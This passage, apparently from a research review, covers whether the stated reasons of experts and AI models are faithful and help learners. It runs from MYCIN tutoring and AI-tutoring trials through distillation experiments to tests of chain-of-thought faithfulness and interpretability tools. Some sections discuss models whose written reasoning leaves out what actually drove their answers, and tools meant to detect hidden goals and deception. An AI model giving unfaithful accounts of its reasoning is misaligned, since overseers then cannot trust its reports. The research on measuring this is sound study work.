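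William Clancey then tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules, through a tutoring program called GUIDON. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, Clancey explains why this was harder than expected. When a user asked MYCIN why it wanted a piece of information, it displayed the rule it was applying, so its answer was faithful by design. But seeing the rule again doesn't teach a student why a child shouldn't have tetracycline.

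The rule against giving tetracycline to children leaves out the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolors the teeth. A student who knows this will find the rule easier to remember and know when to break it. If the infection might kill the child, discolored teeth may be acceptable. Wallis and Shortliffe similarly point out that MYCIN's rules often left out causes that experts knew and novices might need in order to understand a decision.

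Clancey reports that doctors very often could not explain why a rule they followed was correct. When they did have a reason, they gave it so slowly and tentatively that they were evidently not describing steps they had consciously taken. The reason a student needs may therefore have played no part in the expert's decision.

An expert's stated reason may help students learn even if it is false. Medical students used to learn that bacteria "eat" glucose, to help them remember that low glucose in the fluid around the brain is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited this explanation, but Clancey still considers it a useful memory aid. This supports the view that a rationale can teach without being faithful, but only up to a point, because a false explanation is a poor guide to when the rule will fail.

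MYCIN's rules also lacked a strategy. The program tried the rules for each question in the order its developers had entered them, so what it asked next could depend on that arbitrary order. Doctors tend to consider common causes first and ask general questions, such as whether the patient's immune system is weak, before asking about details. Students need to learn such a plan because they cannot check hundreds of rules one after another. Clancey and colleagues later rebuilt the program with an explicit strategy, but needed many hours with the original developers to work out what the rules were for.

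MYCIN's rules showed the same weakness in new situations. In one outbreak, people in the San Francisco Bay Area caught a form of meningitis that patients normally contracted by traveling to the San Joaquin Valley. Unusual winds had carried the organism to the Bay Area. A doctor who understands how the infection spreads can make sense of such cases, but MYCIN's rules could not diagnose them.

Clancey analyzed the rules but did not test students with and without the missing explanations, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Still, the comparison with chick sexing suggests when explanations are worth giving. A sexer doesn't need to know why the bump bulges in males, because the question is always the same and there is never a reason to break the rule. Doctors meet exceptions, and a rule without an explanation does not help them recognize one.

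### What words can carry and what takes practice

Clancey later questioned the whole project of transferring knowledge from experts to students. *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) argues that expertise is knowing how to live in a community, rather than a stock of facts and procedures in someone's head. A medical student has to learn not only a classification of diseases but also where it came from, when it misleads, and how doctors settle disagreements about it.

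This is close to a common argument about tacit knowledge, which is that if experts cannot put everything they know into words, trainees can learn the rest only by doing the work while someone corrects them.

The researchers' own lists of steps and cues support part of this argument. One decision on the colonoscopy list is how hard the surgeon can push without causing harm. A trainee who reads this knows about the danger but still has to learn what too much force feels like. Similarly, a nursing student who reads "sick eyes" knows where to look, but someone probably has to point out a few examples before the student can recognize them.

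However, experts' failure to explain a skill does not prove that nobody can explain it. After a minute's reading, novices could largely match, at least on pictures, the decisions of chick sexers who could not explain how they decided. It took an outsider to turn Carlson's circles into a rule, and interviewers to draw out what surgeons had left unsaid. The argument is stronger as a claim that words are not enough, since the novices had no practice with live chicks and probably could not have done the job.

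It is harder to say how much practice adds, because the experiments varied the verbal instruction more carefully than the practice. Campbell and colleagues gave both groups similar practice and changed the teaching materials. Biederman and Shiffrar's novices did no better on a second attempt without the rule, but that attempt included no correction. The closest evidence comes from the training of professional chick sexers, who apparently reached 95% accuracy through correction alone. Correction may therefore teach the same simple rule more slowly, along with rare types that the rule misses.

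Clancey proposed a way to combine the two but had not tried it. Students would receive MYCIN with some cases it handled well, then look in the clinic for cases where it failed and explain why. They would start from the experts' stated rules and learn the limits of those rules from real patients.

What trainees learn from correction also depends on who or what corrects them. Chick sexers could settle a disagreement by cutting the bird open, but a trainee in a lending office usually has only the officer's opinion. If the officer unknowingly relies on how long applicants have lived at their address, and corrects the trainee's decisions on hundreds of files, the trainee may come to rely on it too, without either of them mentioning it. Correction can therefore pass on a cue that the officer's stated reasons leave out, whether or not the cue predicts repayment. The trainee could learn from which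 loans are repaid instead, but the bank would have to lend to some of the people it now refuses.

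## What learners gain from models' stated reasons

The best evidence of what people learn from a model's explanations comes from trials that later test them on new cases without the model.

### Explanations with and without an answer

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat or fiber. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat, and each fact came up in three questions about different meals. The first question measured what people already knew. On the second, a computerized "Meal Assistant" sometimes helped them. The third, which they answered without help, measured what they had learned:

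learning = (third score − first score) / (1 − first score)

A result of 0.34 means that people closed about a third of the gap between their first score and a perfect one. (Where scores fell, the researchers divided by the first score instead.) Three experiments, with 221 to 268 participants each, varied what the assistant showed:

| What the assistant showed | Gain with its help | Later gain, without help | Later gain on facts where people heard only "correct" or "not quite" |
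|---|---|---|---|
| A recommended answer and an explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| The same, but only after people had given their own answer | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| An explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three designs helped people while they were using them, but only the explanation without a recommended answer taught them more than simple feedback did. Repeating that experiment with new participants gave the same result. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that a recommended answer lets people act without thinking about the explanation. Someone who reads only that avocados are a significant source of fat still has to work out which meal this favors.

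That cannot fully account for the results, because people also learned well (0.32 to 0.35) when the researchers told them whether they had been right and then explained why. This design is much like the one in which people answered first and then saw the assistant's answer, but that one produced no extra learning. People may pay more attention to feedback on their own answer than to advice from a machine. The screen layout may also have mattered, since arrows pointed to the explanation when it appeared alone and to the recommended answer in the other designs.

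The Meal Assistant was a simulation that was always right. Its explanations gave true reasons, but they didn't describe a model's decision, because no model had made one. People still learned from them, which fits the view that a rationale can teach without being faithful. But they learned single facts and remembered them for a few minutes, which is much easier than learning to weigh 13 facts about a patient.

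People can learn even when an AI recommends an answer. Gajos and Mamykina cite a project in which chess players learned from an AI's suggested moves when the moves came with carefully written explanations. They point out that chess players are usually thinking hard already.

### Students and programmers with a chatbot

A learner with a real chatbot can simply ask for the answer. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects students learning mathematics. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes a randomized trial at a large high school in Turkey in the fall of 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute sessions. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that students with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice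 problems correctly than students who practiced alone, but scored 17% worse on a later test. Students with a version that gave hints without revealing the answer solved 127% more practice problems, but did no better or worse on the test than those who practiced alone.

Withholding the answer removed the harm but added no benefit. This is less encouraging than the nutrition result, though the comparison was also harder to beat, since working through problems alone is a good way to learn mathematics. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used the AI also overestimated how much they were learning, so a trainee's own sense of progress is unreliable.

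Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar trial with 52 programmers. All used Python regularly, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, following written instructions and examples. Half, chosen at random, also had access to an assistant running on GPT-4o, which could write both programs in full. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

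The group with the assistant was not significantly faster and scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% difference. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them how to do it.

Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the assistant's users by how they had worked:

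| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then left the writing to it | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 24% |

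Anthropic, where Tamkin works, emphasizes in its summary that the people who learned more had asked the assistant for explanations or asked it conceptual questions. The table fits this, but the groups are tiny and people sorted themselves into them. Someone who wants to understand a library will both ask more questions and do better on a quiz about it. Access to explanations was also not enough by itself. Of the 25 users with recordings, 21 asked for at least one explanation, and the group still scored lower overall.

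These results depend heavily on what the comparison group does. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a mathematics trial with 274 participants, the comparison group received no help. Help written by ChatGPT produced a learning gain of 17%, compared with 1.85% without help, and this gain did not differ significantly from the gain with help written by human tutors. A model's worked solutions can therefore teach people something, but it is harder to establish whether they teach more than the learners' own effort that they replace.

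An explanation can help a learner judge one case without teaching them how to judge the next. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), an AI presented people with evidence about whether news items were real. This improved their judgments by 21% at the time, but their unaided performance on new items fell by 15.3% over the course of the study.

### Explanations from models and from experts

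*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) directly compared expert and model explanations in a study of 144 people recruited online. Participants learned how to find a fault with as few tests as possible, using diagrams of electrical circuits that each had one faulty part. They then had to choose the best first test for new circuits, for blocked water systems, and for finding a number in an ordered list.

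The best test divides the suspects in half, because either result then eliminates as many as possible. Ai and colleagues scored each choice by how much information it would give:

score = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the share of suspects in the smaller group. With eight suspects, a test that splits them four and four scores 1, while a test that separates one from the other seven scores 0.54. (Where no available test could reach 1, the researchers rescaled the scores so that the best one did.)

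During training, 62 people read explanations written by language models, 42 read short ones by experts, and 40 received only feedback on their answers. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of the tasks. Among the 56 people who did well at the start, those who read the experts' explanations chose better circuit tests than those in either other group. Ai and colleagues found this difference only when they later examined subgroups, so it is weak evidence that experts explain better.

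The study is more informative about how to choose explanations. The models' explanations were longer and more elaborate, while the experts' kept to the rule for deciding. Three language models, two of which also wrote explanations for the study, had rated the elaborate style above hand-written explanations that had helped people learn in earlier studies. Some of the explanations they rated highly made the serious error of ignoring the circuit's structure. The researchers had to remove these by hand, which no one would have done for a learner using a model alone.

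The models in this trial explained a strategy that a separate program had learned, not their own decisions. These trials compared help with no help, or one source of help with another, and none varied whether a rationale was faithful. A direct test would need two sets of rationales for the same decisions, equally correct and clear, with only one set naming the cue that drove the model's choices. Learners would then have to decide new cases in which that cue and the cues named in the other set would lead to different decisions.

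### How one model learns from another

Researchers can control what a learner reads much more tightly when the learner is itself a model. Developers often train a small "student" model on text from a stronger "teacher", a process known as distillation:

1. The teacher answers thousands of questions and writes out its reasoning each time. Researchers usually discard the examples in which its answer was wrong.
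2. They train the student to continue each question with the teacher's reasoning and then the answer, adjusting it so that each next piece of the teacher's text becomes more likely.
3. The student answers new questions without the teacher.

The last step measures the same kind of learning as the programmers' quiz. Researchers can also train identical copies of the student model, varying only the reasoning they train on, which nobody can do with people.

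### Reasoning from the wrong maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, chose a teacher whose reasoning they could check completely. It was A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route through a maze. A* gives every square *n* it considers a score:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

The first part, g(n), is the number of steps from the start to that square. The second, h(n), estimates the steps still to go by adding the rows and columns between the square and the goal. A square 7 steps from the start, and 3 columns and 2 rows from the goal, scores 7 + 5 = 12. A* explores the square with the lowest score next and stops when it reaches the goal. A log of this search is a faithful rationale because it records the process that produced the path.

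The researchers trained small language models from scratch, each on 500,000 mazes. Some students saw only each maze and a correct path through it. Others also saw the A* log before the path. For a further group, the researchers shuffled the logs, so that each maze came with the log for a different maze but still with its own correct path. They then counted how often each student found a legal route to the goal in new mazes:

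| Mazes in training | Text in training | New mazes of the same type | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Path only | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Without loops | Right log, then path | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Without loops | Wrong log, then path | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| With loops | Right log, then path | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| With loops | Wrong log, then path | 89.1% | 95.4% |

A log for another maze is neither correct about the student's maze nor faithful to how A* solved it. Yet students trained on such logs did at least as well in all four comparisons, and sometimes much better. They learned to write an irrelevant log before each answer, and none was valid for the maze they were solving.

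The reason irrelevant text helps is unclear. When the researchers mixed right and wrong logs, accuracy fell as the share of wrong logs rose, then recovered as that share approached 100%. They take this to mean that consistency matters more than correctness. Writing any log may also let a model do more computation before it answers. That would fit the view in *State over Tokens* (2025) that reasoning text can help produce an answer without faithfully explaining it.

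Students trained on the right logs didn't always reason validly either. On familiar loop-free mazes, nearly 98% of their correct paths came with a valid log. In a separate experiment on mazes harder than those in training, the figure was 52%. Some students also received further training that rewarded only correct paths. Among those trained on mazes with loops, accuracy on that type rose from 56% to 89%, while the share of correct paths with a valid log fell from 81% to 43%. One illegal step anywhere in a very long log made the whole log invalid, so many of the invalid logs may have been mostly right.

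The models were small and trained only on mazes, though Valmeekam and colleagues report largely similar results with Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained on ordinary language. The experiment also changed correctness and faithfulness together. Separating their effects would require logs that describe the maze accurately but come from a different search method than the one that found the path.

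A person could not use the shuffled logs. A trainee who received every loan decision with notes from another applicant's file, for example, would have to ignore the notes and study the decisions. The student models gained far more from a path with an irrelevant log than from the path alone, so the text helped them in some way that has no obvious human equivalent. An improvement in a student model's score therefore does not show that the teacher's rationale was faithful, or even that it was about the right case.

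### Copying an answer or following the reasoning

A model can also use another model's reasoning just by reading it, as a person would, without any training. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave weaker models the reasoning of stronger ones on the same problem. With the complete text, the weaker models came on average within 0.2 percentage points of the stronger models' accuracy on competition mathematics. One of the weaker models solved only 16% of these problems on its own.

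Much of this gain came from copying the answer. Cheng and colleagues showed the weaker model the reasoning a tenth at a time and made it answer immediately. In 94.5% of the runs where it eventually got the right answer, it did so only once the text had stated that answer. But when they let the weaker model continue the reasoning in its own words, 88% of the first correct answers came before the text had revealed the answer. In about half of the cases they examined more closely, the useful part was a general approach to the problem, and in most of the rest it was a partial calculation.

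The same check would be useful with people. If a trainee reads an expert's complete rationale and then gives the right decision, we learn little, because the rationale usually contains the decision. Stopping the expert halfway and asking the trainee to finish would show whether the reasoning itself helped.

Better models do not necessarily write more helpful reasoning. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) also gave weak models partial reasoning, drawn from about 84,000 texts by 12 models, and averaged the weak models' accuracy over all the points where the reasoning was cut off. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 at solving the problems, but its reasoning ranked eleventh for helping the weak models. One likely reason is that it wrote concisely and left out steps that a weaker model needed, as the expert surgeons did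 when they taught trainees. However, Kimi-K2-Thinking was third for accuracy, and its long, repetitive reasoning was the most helpful of all.

Whether a text helps also depends on who reads it. *Beyond the Answer (2026)* proposes a way to edit reasoning for a particular student model, and it distinguishes what the text contains from how easily that student can use it. An argument may be valid but too hard for one student to learn from, or it may use familiar wording but contain a mistaken step.

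### Text that trains models and tires people

In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) tested the same reasoning on student models and human readers. The questions asked which facts in a short passage were true at the same time. They compared DeepSeek R1's original reasoning with two versions that GPT-4o-mini derived from it: a summary and an explanation written after the answer. They also used correct reasoning that an algorithm assembled from the relevant facts.

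R1's original text produced the most accurate student for three of the four models they trained. The algorithm's correct reasoning was among the least useful, alongside reasoning that was wrong on purpose. Human readers had almost the opposite preferences. The researchers recruited 25 people for each kind of text and had them rate five examples:

| Reasoning text | "I could follow each step" (5 is best) | Mental demand (lower is easier) |
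|---|---|---|
| R1's original | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| Summary | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanation written afterward | 4.28 | 2.92 |
| Algorithm's correct reasoning | 4.84 | 2.31 |

An improvement in a student model is therefore not evidence that the same text would suit a person. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), a companion paper, argues that correct and readable reasoning can limit a student model's accuracy.

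The ratings are weaker evidence of what people could learn, because nobody tested the readers on new questions and a text can be tiring to read but still instructive. R1's text again came last in the "faithfulness" ratings that Bhambri and colleagues report. Readers rated faithfulness by judging whether the reasoning had gaps and whether it agreed with the passage, which they could do without knowing how R1 had reached its answer. As Jacovi and Goldberg warned, such a rating measures plausibility.

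### The formats readers prefer

Readers' preferences are an uncertain guide even to what helps them check a model's work. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people, recruited in university classes, GPT-5's answers to arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats. All the original answers were correct. The researchers then planted one error in some of the texts and asked people to find it:

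| Format | Share who liked it best | Located the planted error | Saw an error in correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan, then the steps | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A series of smaller questions | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |
| A direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| The majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |

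People slightly preferred a plan followed by steps, but they missed more than 40% of the errors in that format. They were much better at finding errors in plain step-by-step reasoning, which they also rated easiest to understand. Headings and plans can make reasoning look well organized without making errors easier to see.

Lim and colleagues report a mismatch between the formats people preferred and how well people performed with them, which is fair for the planned format but somewhat overstated as a general finding. The planned format led plain reasoning by 13 votes to 11. More people chose plain reasoning than any other format as the one in which errors were easiest to detect, and they were right. The smaller-questions format got the most votes for helping people locate an error, and people located 90.5% of the errors in it, though they also raised the most false alarms. The comparison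 is also uneven because, on the factual problems, the researchers could plant errors in only two of the six formats.

An explanation's content may matter more than its layout. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making (2026)* compared explanations by a language model and by experts on questions from the American law school admission test. Participants always saw an AI's suggested answer. With the model's explanations, they accepted 89.2% of the correct suggestions and overcame 47.5% of the wrong ones, compared with 68.3% and 36.2% with the experts' explanations. Even with the model's explanations, people failed to overcome more than half of the AI's mistakes.

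## How to test an expert's rationale and a model's

Nobody can tell from a rationale alone whether it is faithful, so a test has to compare it with other evidence. For an expert, most of that evidence comes from other decisions. With a model, researchers can also rerun the same decision, edit the written reasoning and examine the computation.

### Choosing cases for policy capturing

Policy capturing, which fits a formula to an expert's decisions, depends heavily on the choice of cases. If the cues are uncorrelated and the researchers standardize every variable, the uncertainty in each fitted weight is roughly

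standard error ≈ √[(1 − R²) / (n − k − 1)]

where *n* is the number of cases, *k* is the number of cues and R² is the share of variation in the decisions that the formula explains. A weight usually counts as statistically significant if it is at least twice its standard error.

The prescribing study of British family doctors used ten cases per cue, too few to reliably detect a weight as small as 0.06, the average for family history. If the formula explained half the variation in a doctor's ratings, the study would have needed about 570 cases per doctor to detect such a weight even half the time, and few doctors would rate so many carefully. The method can therefore show that a doctor gave family history much less weight than cholesterol, but not that the doctor ignored it.

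Correlated cues add to the uncertainty. If two cues have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of each cue's estimated weight grows by about two-thirds, because the regression has few cases in which the cues differ. Researchers can invent cases in which the cues vary independently, but some of these patients will be unlike any the doctor has met, and the doctor may judge them differently. Having the doctor judge one set of cases with natural correlations and one without would show whether this matters.

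Including some cases twice also helps, because the correlation between a doctor's first and second ratings of the same cases limits how much of the variation any formula can explain. Formulas explained 78% of the variation in Irish family doctors' judgments of severity. If those doctors' repeated ratings had a correlation of 0.85 (an invented figure), no formula could explain more than 85%. Rules that a weighted sum misses could then account for only 7 points, and the other 15 would be inconsistency. However, if the doctors remembered their first ratings, they would seem more consistent than they were.

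### Recognition and attention

An expert who can't put weights into words or numbers may still recognize them on a chart, as some of the family doctors did. The other charts need careful selection, because even a doctor with good self-knowledge may fail if all the charts are very similar. Giving the charts to a colleague who has seen the doctor's decisions would also help. If the colleague does equally well, the doctor's success isn't evidence of privileged access.

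Another option is to have experts think aloud as they decide. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, cite Fox and colleagues' meta-analysis of 94 studies, which found that simply thinking aloud had no detectable average effect on accuracy. Asking people to describe or explain their thinking was associated with changes in performance. Both results fit Ericsson and Simon's theory of verbal reports.

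Eye trackers and computer logs record which information an expert looked at, so they are better at ruling out a cue than at confirming that it was used. If a loan officer never opened the page with the applicant's address and had no other way to know it, the address can't have affected the decision. If the officer spent a minute on that page, the address may have determined the decision or had little or no effect, as when family doctors looked up information that barely affected their prescriptions. Logging can also change the behavior it records, because an officer who has to click to reveal each cue may skip some that would have been visible on paper.

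### Why researchers cannot rerun an expert

To test whether a cue affects experts' decisions, researchers can randomly assign experts to one of two versions of a case that differ only in that cue. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a large difference in their decisions is good evidence that the cue caused it. Spamann and Klöhn used this method to show that a defendant's character influenced federal judges.

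Detecting a small effect requires many experts. If about half of officers would normally refuse an application, a study needs roughly 390 officers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points. It would be hard to recruit that many volunteers in most professions.

As with the judges, a difference between groups does not show whose rationale was false. Šekrst and Geld note that Smith and Miller raised a similar objection in 1978 to Nisbett and Wilson's studies.

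Showing both versions to the same officer would avoid this, but the officer may recognize the second file. They may then repeat their earlier answer to seem consistent, or notice that only the address has changed and guess what the study is about. Researchers can disguise the second file with a new name and a few harmless changes, mix it with many others, or wait several months. However, the disguise might affect the decision, and the officer's policy may change during the wait. Policy capturing avoids the recognition problem by using many different cases.

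### Rerunning a model with one cue changed

Researchers can rerun a model without this problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses an applicant in 130 of 200 runs when the file shows a short stay at the address, and in 90 of 200 when it shows a long one. The short stay raised the refusal rate by 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5. Ignoring sampling error, at least 40 of the 130 refusals therefore depended on the length of stay. If only five of the 130 rationales mention it, the rationales for most of those 40 refusals are incomplete.

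Even so, researchers can't say which 40 they are. The model's answers vary from run to run, so rerunning it gives a probability for this file but doesn't identify the cause of any one refusal. This is still far more specific than anything researchers can learn about an officer by comparing groups.

The hint experiment finds influences that the reasoning left out, by starting with a cue that changed the answer and looking for it in the reasoning. *Position* (2026) describes a test for stated reasons that had no influence. Researchers change a factor in the question that was described as decisive in the reasoning, then check whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. For example, if a model's stated reason for refusing a loan is missed payments, a researcher can resubmit the file with a clean record. A second refusal would show that the missed payments were not decisive, though they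 may have been one of several reasons, each sufficient on its own.

The altered case also has to make sense. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that one published method for changing a single concept at a time produced medically inconsistent patients when applied to breast cancer records. A model's response to an impossible patient may reveal little about how it treats real ones. This kind of test also covers only the cues that someone thought to change.

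### Changing the written reasoning

Researchers can also leave the question alone and alter the chain-of-thought. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, the 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues, set out four ways to do this and tried them on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly with a model of 175 billion parameters:

| Change to the reasoning | What happened | What the test can rule out |
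|---|---|---|
| Cut it short and ask for an answer | Having the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, and more than 60% on algebra problems | That the answer was settled before the model wrote anything |
| Insert a mistake and let the model continue | Broadly the same pattern across question sets | That the model ignored what it had written |
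| Replace it with rows of dots | Accuracy did not rise above the level without reasoning | That reasoning helped only by giving the model more text to process |
| Reword the first part and let the model continue | Accuracy stayed about the same | That the exact wording carried a hidden code |

In one problem, 30% of an imaginary population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The right answer, 7.2%, was among the options. The researchers changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning. The model clearly used the altered text, because it then calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%.

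Written reasoning can influence an answer without improving it. On a set of logic questions, it raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet it affected the answers more than on any other task except algebra. Lanham and colleagues did not treat any of their four tests as proof of faithfulness, because each can rule out only one way for reasoning to be unfaithful.

The tests can make a step in a model's rationale look less or more important than it was. When a step is deleted, the model may fill it in from what it learned in training and give the same answer, so the step looks unnecessary even though the model used the same fact. A planted mistake can make a step look necessary when it wasn't, because a model may follow a false statement in front of it even if it would otherwise have reached its answer by another route.

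### Removing a step from the weights

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, tried to prevent this kind of recovery by changing the model itself. They worked with four small models and four sets of multiple-choice questions:

1. The model writes its reasoning, and the researchers split it into sentences.
2. For each sentence, they train a separate copy of the model to make that sentence's main words less likely. The training changes only the layers thought to store facts.
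3. They ask each copy the original question and have it answer without writing any reasoning.
4. If any copy gives a different answer from the original model, they count the reasoning as faithful.

They also checked that the training had not simply damaged the model. The copies gave the same answers as the original on at least 95% of other questions from the same set, and their scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

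Removing a step changed the answer for 22% to 71% of the reasoning texts, depending on the model and the questions. In 12 of 16 comparisons, this rate was higher than the rate for inserted mistakes. Tutek and colleagues call the rate of changed answers after removal a lower bound on faithfulness. A model that loses one route to its answer may use another, or the training may fail to remove the right information.

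It may not strictly be a lower bound. A text passes if removing any one of its sentences changes the answer, so longer texts have more chances to pass by accident. If each removal had a 3% chance of changing the answer for unrelated reasons, a five-sentence text would have about a 14% chance of passing by accident. In one example, one of the sentences whose removal weakened the original answer was the sentence that stated that answer. Making a model less likely to write "the answer is B" could make it less likely to choose B, whatever its reasons were.

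The test also applies only where the model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning, which excludes problems it needs written reasoning to solve. People's ratings of how well a step supported the answer had a correlation of only 0.15 with the effect of removing that step, so they were a poor guide to which steps mattered.

### Planting a preference

Most tests of a model's reasons have no known correct answer to check them against. Researchers can create one by training the model to have random preferences, as Plunkett and colleagues did. This method shows what a model can report under favorable conditions, but a preference learned from a few thousand examples may be easier to describe than one learned from all the model's training text. The training may also fail to produce exactly the intended preference, so researchers have to compare the model's report with its choices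 too.

### Identifying an internal state and explaining it

Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for the computation behind a decision. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found internal activity that seemed to represent Texas before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced that activity with activity associated with California, the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld consider this the best available standard because the explanation led to a prediction that could have failed. But the researchers first had to train a more readable substitute for the model, then do a lot of work by hand for each question.

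A natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, is much easier to use. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns an internal state into a short English description, and a second copy, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an internal state. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstructed state is close to the original. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60 to 80% of the variation in the original states.

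Šekrst and Geld argue that this reward does not make the descriptions good explanations. Suppose that, while a model assesses a loan, the verbalizer writes "a short stay at the address, which is leading the model to refuse". The first half may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right state. A trainee wants to know the second half, but the verbalizer could earn the same reward even if that half were false. The state might be part of a summary of the file that has no effect on the decision. Detecting a state, like recording that a doctor looked at a cue, does not show that it influenced the decision.

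Anthropic's own checks partly support this argument. Deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but false claims on a related subject also helped more than false claims on an unrelated one. A false claim can therefore improve a description's score if it is close to the truth. The trends were noisy, and all the deleted claims concerned the text the model was reading, not what the model was doing with it.

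Anthropic also tests the descriptions by intervening on the model. In one case, the verbalizer's description indicated that Claude was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse" in the description, converted both versions back into internal states, and shifted the model's state in the direction from the first to the second. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such a result shows that an internal state affects the output, and they propose testing a sample of the verbalizer's claims in this way. They point out that independent checks are hardest to find for hidden goals and deception, which the tool is most needed to detect.

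### Whether the tests agree

These tests often give different results, which suggests that they don't all measure the same thing. Zaman and Srivastava applied several of them to the same texts. Among the texts that the hint test had labeled unfaithful and that the unlearning test could evaluate, at least half passed the unlearning test for one Llama model, regardless of the questions or the hint. A Gemma model showed the reverse pattern, passing more often when the researchers replaced its reasoning with dots and less often under unlearning. Results can also vary within one test. For one type of hint, Young found that agreement between methods of detecting an acknowledgment was as low as 0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

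Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained models to do better on one test and checked whether they also improved on others. Training on a test that alters the text in one way improved scores on tests that alter it differently in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. Training on the unlearning test improved scores on the text-altering tests more often, in 47 of 55 comparisons. The tests are therefore related, but a model that has learned to pass one may still fail another.

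A benchmark with trusted labels could show which tests are reliable. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two specialists in language models label more than 1,000 reasoning texts as faithful or unfaithful. The two discussed their disagreements and dropped the cases they could not settle. The researchers then compared eleven detection methods with the labels, scoring each on how well it found unfaithful texts without raising false alarms (100 is perfect). For Llama 3.1 on logic questions, a language model acting as judge scored 77.7, the best method that altered the text or the question scored 52.6, and random guessing scored 35.4.

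Shen and colleagues conclude that such judges consistently do best, but for Gemini 2.5 Flash on biology questions, all five alteration tests scored higher than both judges. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) used the same benchmark with different models and a different measure of accuracy. With Qwen3, a judge averaged about 0.57 across the benchmark's four question sets, where 0.5 is chance. Answer tracing, which tracks the probability of the answer as the reasoning unfolds, averaged about 0.66, although it was among the weaker methods in the original study.

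The labels are also limited because the annotators could not see how a model had reached its answer and relied on signs in the text, such as skipped steps and one-sided explanations. A text can skip steps and still be faithful, or show none of these signs and be unfaithful. Scoring against these labels favors a judge that looks for the same signs over a test that examines what caused the answer. Wang and colleagues' own method, which reads internal states, did better than the judge, but it was trained on these labels, so it may partly have learned to predict what looks unfaithful to an annotator.

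Using the benchmark's labels correctly took some care because, according to *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), its documentation at first reversed the meanings of the four label codes. The labels themselves were unaffected, and the maintainers later corrected the documentation.

Checking whether answers are correct cannot replace these tests. The benchmark contains 185 correct answers with reasoning labeled unfaithful and 189 wrong answers with reasoning labeled faithful. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) measured how much models depend on the steps that their text presents as support, and found that this dependence was also only weakly or inconsistently related to correctness.

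### Predicting new decisions

One test works for both experts and models. Readers see a decision and predict what the expert or model will decide in new cases. Some readers also see the rationale. If the rationale describes how the decision was made, it should make their predictions more accurate, and the size of that improvement is the rationale's simulatability.

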